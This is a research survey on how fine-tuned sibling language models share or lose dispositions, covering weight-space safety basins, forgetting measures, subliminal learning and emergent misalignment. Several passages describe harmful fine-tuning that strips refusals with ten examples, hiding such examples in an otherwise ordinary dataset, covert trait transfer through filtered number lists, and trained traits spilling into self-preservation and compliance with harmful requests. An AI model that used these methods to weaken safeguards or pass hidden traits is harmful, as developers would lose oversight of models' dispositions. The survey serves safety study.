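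Yet a small amount of harmful training data undoes these refusals. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2 percent of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2 percent, and Vicuna complied with 89.2 percent, up from 2.5 percent. Peng and colleagues describe this as dragging the model out of its safety basin. But they measured the basin's extent in random directions, which doesn't show how far the weights can move in a harmful direction before leaving it.

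They also propose using the basin's average depth to measure how risky a model is to fine-tune. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna and did stay slightly safer, but this compares only two models, and both complied with most of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten examples.

The basin also depends on the prompts. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on six adversarial prompts that others had designed to get past its refusals, and four succeeded. Small random changes to the weights made these attacks much less successful. Weight changes too small to affect answers to plainly worded requests can therefore change answers to adversarial ones.

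In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how safety changes as a model's weights move in two directions. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version to get an alignment direction, and fine-tuned on harmful examples to get a harmful direction. Safety held over a long distance along the alignment direction but fell quickly along the harmful one. They call this pattern a narrow safety basin and conclude that moving at right angles to the alignment direction compromises safety.

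That conclusion is too broad. Nearly every direction in such a large space is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, including the random ones along which Peng and colleagues found safety intact, so orthogonality can't be what makes the harmful direction harmful. Yang and colleagues reply in effect that the harmful direction is even closer to orthogonal than random directions are, with a cosine of 0.0006 compared with 0.0085. But random directions over seven billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the random baseline is hard to interpret.

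Their defense penalizes movement off the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In tests where up to 20 percent of the training data was harmful, it lowered the average share of harmful outputs from 21.5 to 4.1 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the task. The penalty may also make the whole update smaller, so these figures alone don't show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of direction.

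### Nested basins and a formal bound

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the random tests to several abilities by adding random noise to every weight of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's safety score stayed perfect with noise of standard deviation up to 0.001, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge were unchanged up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

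Chen and colleagues describe these regions as nested, with narrower basins for particular skills near a broad basin for basic language ability. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the safety basin was about as wide as the basic one, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic one. Larger Qwen models had wider basins. They attribute the broad basin to pretraining and the narrower ones to later stages, but they mapped only finished chat models, so they inferred the order in which the basins formed.

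The flat floor appears only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. With a score based on probabilities, the landscape was smooth, so the model's outputs do change inside the basin. For example, the altered versions of Qwen used different words to refuse a request for help with hacking. Two models in the same basin can pass the same test and still differ in other ways.

Chen and colleagues then derive a guarantee that covers every possible fine-tune. Let p be a model's average score when one adds random noise of standard deviation σ to its weights. After a fine-tune that moves the weights by a distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

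Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The formula then gives the following.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed safety score under noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The guarantee has almost vanished at a distance of 0.01, yet the noise typically moves the weights a distance of σ√n, or about 251. The two scales, σ and σ√n, differ by √n, the same factor as in the continuity argument, which is about 84,000 for seven billion weights. The guarantee has to hold for the worst direction, and the noise almost never points that way. The guarantee also applies only to the fine-tune with noise added, which is a different model from the one released.

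Chen and colleagues list distances for several actual models, which all lie far outside the guaranteed region.

| Distance from the Qwen2.5-7B chat model to | Units |
|---|---|
| A fine-tune on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| A fine-tune on ordinary instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| The same, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Its pretrained base model | 26 |
| The official long-context version | 152 |
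| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tunes stay within the 251-unit basin and that harmless fine-tuning there should preserve earlier abilities. But the pretrained base model is also well within 251 units, and Hu and colleagues found it much less safe than the chat model. Chen and colleagues didn't test base models, on the grounds that they can't hold a conversation. The long-context version is almost six times farther away, yet Chen and colleagues use it as their example of a benign fine-tune.

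The model trained on harmful examples is the closest on the list. As the weights moved in its direction, safety collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. Chen and colleagues stretched each direction to the length of the random noise to draw these curves, so the collapse may occur somewhat past the fine-tuned model's weights.

They found a similar contrast between a gradient computed from insecure code and one computed from secure code. The model kept its general knowledge for about the same distance when its weights were moved along either gradient, but it stopped behaving safely much sooner along the insecure-code gradient. Training on insecure code is a known cause of emergent misalignment.

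In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues pretrained a model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on web text after adding noise to the weights and after fine-tuning, which allows a direct comparison of random and trained changes. The lengths below are calculated from the units they give.

| Change to the weights | Length | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.05 |
| Random noise | 113 | 3.13 |
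| Fine-tuning on instructions | 1.1 | 3.13 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 1.1 | 4.27 |
| Fine-tuning on other web text | 1.1 | 4.90 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 1.1 | 5.04 |

Even the mildest fine-tuning did as much damage as noise a hundred times as long as the change it made to the weights. Matching the damage from fine-tuning on the other web text would take noise about 260 times as long. That ratio is far below √n, which is about 11,000 here, so fine-tuning seems to move the weights in a direction much more damaging than a random one but much less damaging than the worst one.

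Chen and colleagues argue that a model's resistance to noise puts a practical upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, and they report a strict correspondence between the two. Training with added noise did improve resistance to both noise and fine-tuning harm. But a version trained with mild continuous dropout, which randomly disturbs a network's internal signals, was an exception. It withstood strong noise much better than the ordinary version (a loss of 4.97 compared with 7.41), yet it did worse after the longest fine-tuning on web text (10.42 compared with 8.53).

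### Which measures predict forgetting

If distance in weights predicts differences in behavior poorly, another measure of change may do better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for one that predicts forgetting, the loss of older abilities during fine-tuning, under both reinforcement learning and imitation. They had noticed that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than imitation at the same accuracy on the new task.

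The researchers compared candidate predictors in a toy setting because it let them train hundreds of networks per method. They first trained a small image classifier to sort clothing and to identify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label, so many different sets of outputs were equally correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

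For each measure, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for. The output measures use the digit images from the new task.

| Change between the base model and the fine-tune | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tune first | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs, straight-line distance | 0.56 |
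| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, distance weighted by sensitivity (Fisher) | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal features, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Internal features, straight-line distance | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities, and the spectral norm measures how much a change to a weight matrix can stretch its input. All three weight measures did much worse than KL divergence. They did not include ordinary straight-line distance in weights, which is unlikely to have done much better. Straight-line distance between outputs also did poorly, so comparing outputs is not enough by itself.

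All the figures in the table come from the toy setting. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, science and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They report an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting, but no corresponding figures for weight changes.

They also tested whether KL divergence itself matters. For the toy task, they calculated the correct labels that would change the model's outputs least, and training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base model. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Keeping only the correct answers changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives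 a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original distribution. Imitating a teacher who always gives the rarer correct answer would give a divergence of 2.30 and the same accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that weight measures can mislead. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights. They traced this to the number format, in which very small updates are lost to rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was identical and weights changed throughout the model.

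Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence was weaker. They trained two small models on three tasks by three methods, and measured forgetting with two safety tests as well as tests of other abilities. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). The divergences range from 0.4 to 1,255, and taking their logarithm raises the correlation to about 0.62. If we leave out reinforcement learning, where both quantities tend to be low, the correlation in their published figures is only about 0.37.

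KL divergences from different training tasks are especially hard to compare. After the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was trained to imitate its own correct answers to knowledge questions, the divergence was 3.0 and its scores on other tasks fell by 14 points. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, the divergence was 34.9, but the scores fell by only 0.9 points. KL divergence on the new task may therefore predict forgetting well when the task stays fixed and poorly across tasks. That would explain much of the difference between the two papers' results.

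### Restored behavior with edited weights

The main problem so far has been that models with similar weights can behave differently. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found the reverse, that models can be far apart in weights and behave alike. They edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusals and, in a separate experiment, to shorten answers. They then gave the edited models ordinary further training to see whether the old behavior would return and whether the edit to the weights would survive.

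| Average over five models | Harmful requests refused (%) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 108 |
| After the edit | 6 | 61 |
| After imitation training | 61 | 69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7 | 59 |

Imitation training undid only about 1 percent of the edit but removed 69 percent of its effect on refusals, even though only about 0.1 percent of the training examples were refusals. Across all 20 runs, the amount of behavior that returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit the training had reversed (r = 0.23). The imitation and reinforcement learning runs used different data, so their results don't show which method is gentler.

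A second measure compares the whole training update with the whole edit. By this measure, no run reversed more than 0.79 percent of the edit, so the retrained model must still be at least about 99 percent as far from the original as the edited model was. In one of the five models, refusals returned fully to their original level, although its weights came no meaningfully closer to the original's. Training must have restored refusals by some means other than reversing the edit, but Glass and colleagues did not identify it.

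Checking that an edit is still present in the weights therefore can't replace testing the model. A company that wants to know whether two of its fine-tunes still share a safety behavior also needs to test them, because they may share it even if their weights differ in exactly the place the behavior once depended on.

### What a model's position does reveal

We can still infer something about how a model was fine-tuned from its position in weight space. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Gueta and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, while models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. Models at points between members of a cluster performed about as well as the members, and sometimes better.

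Kawamoto and colleagues found the same pattern in the angles between task vectors. Updates to one base model pointed in far more similar directions when they came from the same task. Someone with a collection of known fine-tunes could therefore make a good guess at the training data of an unknown fine-tune of the same base model, and training data strongly affects a model's dispositions.

This is the best argument for treating a model's location in weight space as evidence of its behavior, but the inference is indirect. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models all learned from the same data and still used different shortcuts. A fine-tune's location also probably reflects most of its training data, whereas a few examples can determine a disposition. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of Llama 2's refusals. If a developer mixed such examples into a large, otherwise ordinary dataset,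 the resulting model might fall in the same cluster as ordinary fine-tunes whether or not it still refused harmful requests.

### Measures that track dispositions

A useful measure of closeness has to give more weight to the directions in which behavior is sensitive. KL divergence does this automatically. For two models whose weights differ by a small vector Δ,

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction in weight space affects the output probabilities on the chosen inputs. Suppose F is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another, with no interaction between them. Changing the first by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.5, while changing the second by 1 gives 0.005. The second model is ten times as far away and a hundred times as close in its outputs.

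This approximation holds only over short distances, and computing the full matrix F is infeasible for a large model. That may be partly why the Fisher-weighted distance in the toy experiment fell so far short of KL divergence.

KL divergence also limits how much two models' dispositions can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the rates at which they show any yes-or-no behavior on a set of prompts differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence over complete answers to those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points. Unlike the continuity bound, this one has no unknown constant K.

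The divergence is still of limited use for long answers because it adds up over tokens. An average of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens comes to 0.5, which allows a difference of 50 percentage points, and a total of 2 or more allows any difference at all. Most of the divergences in *Retaining by Doing* were above 2.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of measure. As the earlier two-feature example showed, two models can give identical outputs on ordinary prompts and still differ in how often they flatter users.

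Distance in weights alone is a poor guide to difference in behavior. The Qwen Instruct and Thinking models, for example, are close in weights but answer very differently. The best way to compare how much two fine-tunes flatter is therefore to give both models prompts that invite flattery and score the answers. Measuring KL divergence on the same prompts is a reasonable second choice, and it can reveal changes that the scoring misses. If only the weights are available, the direction of the difference between them is more informative than its length, provided there are other fine-tunes to compare it with.

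## What sibling fine-tunes share because of their common origin

If two companies fine-tune the same base model on similar customer-service data, their models may end up similar because they started from the same weights, or because they were trained on similar examples with similar methods. To separate these causes, researchers have to compare sibling models with models that had the same fine-tuning but started from unrelated base models.

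A simple formula shows which comparison matters. Write the score on some disposition for a model with base b and training data d as

s(b, d) = μ + β_b + δ_d + ε,

where μ is the overall average, β_b is the base model's contribution, δ_d is the training data's, and ε covers everything else, including chance. Suppose that, across many models, the variances of the last three terms are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Siblings trained on different data then correlate at 0.6, unrelated models trained on the same data at 0.3, and siblings trained on the same data at 0.9. The 0.9 alone would not show whether the base or the data mattered more.

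### The same training on different base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this comparison for cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose a higher number when the question mentions a high one. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets that the developers had originally used for them, with three random seeds for each pairing. Their bias score, from −1 to 1, compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing an irrelevant detail.

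Each fine-tune had 32 scores, one per bias. Itzhak and colleagues found that grouping the fine-tunes by base model gave more coherent clusters of scores than grouping them by instruction data. Changing the seed made only a small difference. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, which makes a large effect of the base model more likely, but the result also held for fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike.

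The two base models showed little of these biases before instruction tuning. Their scores on the three biases that the researchers examined closely were all between −0.03 and 0.09. After the original instruction tuning, the score for belief bias (letting prior beliefs influence a judgment of logic) on valid arguments was 0.50 in T5 and −0.32 in OLMo. Siblings may therefore inherit a tendency to develop a bias under instruction tuning, which tests of the pretrained model could miss.

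Reward models provide more direct evidence about values. They score other models' answers during reinforcement learning and are usually fine-tunes of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored a large set of words as answers to questions about the greatest or the worst thing ever. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

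Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, so it predates the preference training. When they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the contrast appeared again, and it persisted as they varied the source and amount of data. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and the experiments compare only two model families. In the group's earlier work, the choice of family accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in how far reward models' word rankings differed.

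*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favor text from their own base model, ranking it higher than other reward models do. This held even after separating the reward models by training data. Training data also had an effect, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favored text written by Tulu models.

### How training on one trait shifts others

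These comparisons concern the dispositions models end up with. Hunter and colleagues instead measured how far training moves a model from where it started, and by that measure the training mattered more than the base model.

The researchers tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in four ways: a standing instruction to display the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, imitation, and reinforcement learning. The first two leave the weights unchanged. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which is from another family. Some methods did not suit some models, which left 240 runs. The researchers excluded 24 of these because they failed to strengthen the intended trait.

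After each run they scored the model on all 24 traits. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A→B) = z_B(after eliciting A) − z_B(before),

where z_B converts each rating from 0 to 100 into log-odds, averages over the test questions and divides by a standard deviation. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait, but some cases were striking. Training by imitation to be cooperative raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and training to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, averaged over the three models.

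The next table shows how well forecasts matched the spillover from imitation training, measured by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean a forecast put every pair of traits in the right order.

| Forecast | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A standing instruction, same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training on other traits, same model | 0.58 |
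| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Training on data that target no trait, same model | 0.34 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The 0.71 is evidence against a large role for common origin in these changes. Different models given the same examples changed in more similar ways than one model trained by two methods. One of the three pairs shares an origin, since Qwen3.5-9B descends from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but that can't account for the whole result. The average correlation over the three pairs was 0.69, so even if the two Qwen models had matched perfectly, the two pairs that include Nemotron would have to average about 0.53.

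Itzhak and colleagues' finding does not contradict this one, because spillover measures only how much a trait changes from each model's starting score. Two unrelated models can become more compliant by the same amount and still differ in compliance as much as before.

All three models also had similar groups of traits that rose and fell together. One group included narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. Known correlations between human personality traits predicted part of the spillover too, at 0.32. Unrelated models may therefore have similar trait structures because they all learned from human writing.

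### Drift toward the base model

Drift, Hunter and colleagues' term for the average spillover from training on other traits, bears more directly on common origin. Imitation training tended to make Qwen3.5-9B claim sentience more (by 0.72), refuse fewer harmful requests (0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99), whatever trait the training targeted. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B thus tended to move back toward the dispositions the model had before its developer's later training.

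Part of that correlation may come from how the two quantities are calculated. Both subtract the same measured scores for Qwen3.5-9B, so any error in those scores makes them look more alike. A score near the end of the scale also has room to move only toward the middle. The correlation falls to 0.72 when the researchers control for the starting level. They also trained three copies of each model on data that targeted no trait. For Qwen3.5-9B, the changes were smaller and correlated at only 0.43 with the difference between the base and the finished model.

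The common drift may also come from outside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, so every fine-tune was imitating much the same writer. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, one at a time. Its traits moved toward the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but the correlation for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance.

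The 0.88 therefore shows where siblings of one model tend to go, but not that unrelated models would go elsewhere. Most chat models probably refuse more than the pretrained models they came from, so many of them could lose refusals in the same way.

The experiments were also small. The imitation runs used rank-32 LoRA, and the Qwen models received only about seven updates from one pass through 50 examples in batches of eight. Each combination had one seed, except in the runs on neutral data. One language model judged all the answers, though its ratings correlated at 0.92 with a second judge's on 1,200 of them.

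### Subliminal learning

A common origin can also let one model pick up another's traits from seemingly unrelated output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything related to owls and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally failed to appear when the teacher and student started from different models.

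They also gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should matter. A short version uses the Fisher matrix F from the previous section. Let the student start at θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + τ, with τ small. The KL divergence between them on the training inputs is about ½τᵀFτ, and the first training step, with learning rate η, moves the student by ηFτ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's task vector is

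τ · (ηFτ) = ητᵀFτ ≥ 0,

because F has no negative curvature. Whatever the inputs are, the step cannot point away from the teacher. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as the loss on answers that praise owls, the student's step will also lower that loss or leave it unchanged. Training on sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full probabilities adds noise but does not change the average step.

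In a toy example, a model has two weights, both zero at the start. Its preference for owls is w₁ + w₂, and its output on number prompts is w₁. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves both weights to 0.1, for a preference of 0.2. Training a sibling student on only the teacher's numbers moves w₁ to 0.1, which gives it a preference of 0.1. If an unrelated student computes its preference as w₂ − w₁, learning the same numbers lowers its preference to −0.1. Siblings share the same accidental links between unrelated outputs, but in other models those links may differ or have the opposite sign.

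The argument guarantees only the direction of a small first step. It doesn't establish how large the effect will be or rule out transfer between unrelated models.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether arbitrary features of the weights carry the trait. They added random noise to the weights of a small Gemma model and of Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations, such as one between cats and nine lives, carried the trait. They did not give teacher and student different noise, which would have shown whether the noise has to be shared.

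### An explanation by steering vectors

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes what the student learns in terms of its activations, the internal values a model computes as it runs. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in much the same way. Blank and colleagues averaged this shift over many inputs to get a teacher vector, and measured how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations. The student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher vector during training, whereas a student trained on neutral numbers had an alignment of only about 0.1.

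To test whether these directions matter, they removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the behavior. The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the model's stated preference when added directly, the better that preference tended to transfer (a correlation of 0.75).

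On this account, a steering vector changes the model's words in meaningful ways and its numbers in accidental ways. Filtering the data leaves only the accidental effects, but a sibling can recover the whole vector from them. A vector for the same trait would change a different model's numbers differently. In a test with Qwen and OLMo, adding a model's own trait vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the trait's influence. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

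Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with part of this. Their students learned a steering vector from teachers that had been steered with one, but not from teachers that had been prompted. The two papers used different models and reference directions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the shift caused by a prompt to love the animal, while Hadley and Gultepe used a direction for the animal as a topic. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector from scratch on the prompted teachers' numbers, at one layer, and it did not reliably produce the preference. The vector account may therefore hold only for some models.

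### Transfer without a common origin

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require a shared starting point. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 160 million and one billion weights, only some of which had started pretraining from the same random weights. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal with that of controls trained on neutral numbers.

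In the table, a difference in "pretraining data" means the same texts in a different order for Pythia, and different texts for OLMo. Each gain is the median, in percentage points, over the students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student share | Pythia students above every control (%) | Gain | OLMo students above every control (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 | 86 | 9.6 |
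| Random starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16 | 1.9 | 48 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, as do the tests between Pythia and OLMo, where 14 percent of students beat every control. But transfer was far stronger within one pretrained model than in any other case. The number-list results suggest that a common origin helps transfer a great deal, but they show that it isn't necessary.

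"Shared initialization" can refer to two different sets of weights. The gradient argument is about the weights at the start of fine-tuning, which are the same for siblings. The models in the second row of the table shared only their random weights before pretraining. Frankle and colleagues had found that larger image networks that share only those weights are usually not linearly connected, so it is not surprising that these pairs transfer much less than siblings do. In OLMo, sharing the random weights brought no advantage at all.

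Tang and colleagues also looked for any clear success across many training settings. This is a good way to show that transfer can happen, but it does not measure how large the effect normally is. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Earlier experiments with larger models and fewer settings could easily have missed effects of a few percentage points.

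In a second type of experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Siblings had no consistent advantage in this setup. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base did.

Much of this transfer may be ordinary, though. Even when the text never mentions a bear, the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability, and the student can copy that directly. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, and transfer fell sharply when they removed 43 animal-name tokens. Some transfer remained between copies of one model, but almost none passed from the smaller Pythia model to one with 410 million weights. This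 fits the view that unrelated models learn mostly from signals any student could use, while siblings also have a hidden channel.

It is still unclear how a preference passes between unrelated models when the student sees only numbers. How often each number appears may matter. In Pythia, artificial lists that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer within one model, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Tang and colleagues did not show that frequencies also explain transfer between models.

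The findings also conflict on which training methods produce transfer. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with low-rank training and an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, while Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favorite rather than for the favorite itself.

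Most of these experiments concern models' favorite animals. Developers who train one model on a sibling's output need to know whether more serious dispositions pass as easily from one to the other.

### Internal directions and attention heads

Two studies of emergent misalignment found that separately trained siblings produce the same bad behavior at least partly in the same way, as they might if they share internal mechanisms.

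Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that others had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. The training had shifted their internal values in nearly the same direction. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, the three scored 0.90, while versions with random weight changes scored 0.11.

The direction seems to come from the original model that all the fine-tunes share. Nadaf ran that model on identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. This gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Adding these directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, whereas a random direction of the same size had no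 such effect. Removing the directions from a misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misaligned answers, so they are not the only cause of the behavior.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components shared by three fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same subjects. They examined 368 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original one and measured how far this moved the original's internal state in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If every head were equally likely to rank highly, the expected number of such heads would be below 0.001. That comparison exaggerates how surprising the overlap is, because heads shortly before the layer where they took the measurement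 may rank highly after any fine-tuning.

They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's while it wrote its answers.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers (%) | After replacing the top five heads (%) | After replacing random heads in the same layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

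The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the output of the three common heads from one misaligned model into another and measured the preference for harmful answers over good ones. The transplants restored between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the recipient's own heads. These tests used only nine prompts, and all three models had the same training recipe.

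Neither study repeated the harmful training on an unrelated base model, which would isolate the effect of common origin. Shared directions also need not be specific to misalignment. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured the average internal shift in 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained toward a different trait. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly in the same direction, and a common component made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed that component, the shifts for traits that had behaved as opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs. So some of the internal similarity between siblings seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning one model on similar kinds of data.

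### Fingerprints of lineage

Siblings keep recognizable traces of their base model, so it may be possible to identify that base from their outputs. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models, turned the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compressed these into a short vector per model. A classifier using these vectors told documented relatives from random pairs almost perfectly, scoring up to 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. Prompts made of random words worked about as well. The test is fairly easy, however, because two models picked at random usually differ in much more than their base.

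They also tracked how the vector changes under fine-tuning. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved its vector by 0.69, and training it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80, so most of the change came within the first ten examples. The overall pattern remained recognizable, though the distances would be easier to interpret if compared with the typical distance between unrelated models.

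*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares 32 models by how they continue 250 incomplete statements of fact. For each statement, it records the 20 next tokens ranked highest in each model, read from a layer near the end. The similarity of two models is the average overlap between their lists, minus the overlap expected from common words.

| Relationship | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
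| Fine-tune and its base model | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their data were about as similar as a fine-tune and its base, so similar behavior isn't always a sign of shared weights. But the first two rows contain just three pairs each, and the fine-tunes in the second row were all distillations of DeepSeek-R1, which involve heavy retraining. Before the correction for common words, the pairs in the second row averaged 0.39, while Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruct version scored 0.81.

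For all five R1 distillations tested, the method ranked the true base among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it ranked the base first for only one. In two cases, the closest model was the instruct version of the same base, which is a sibling of the distillation.

Weight-based fingerprints can fade with long training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two such measures dropped clearly for some extensively fine-tuned models, while a fingerprint based on the model's internal computation stayed close to 1.

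A surviving fingerprint is weak evidence that a disposition has survived, as is a fine-tune's position in weight space. Training on a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals but might hardly change how it completes statements about geography or history.
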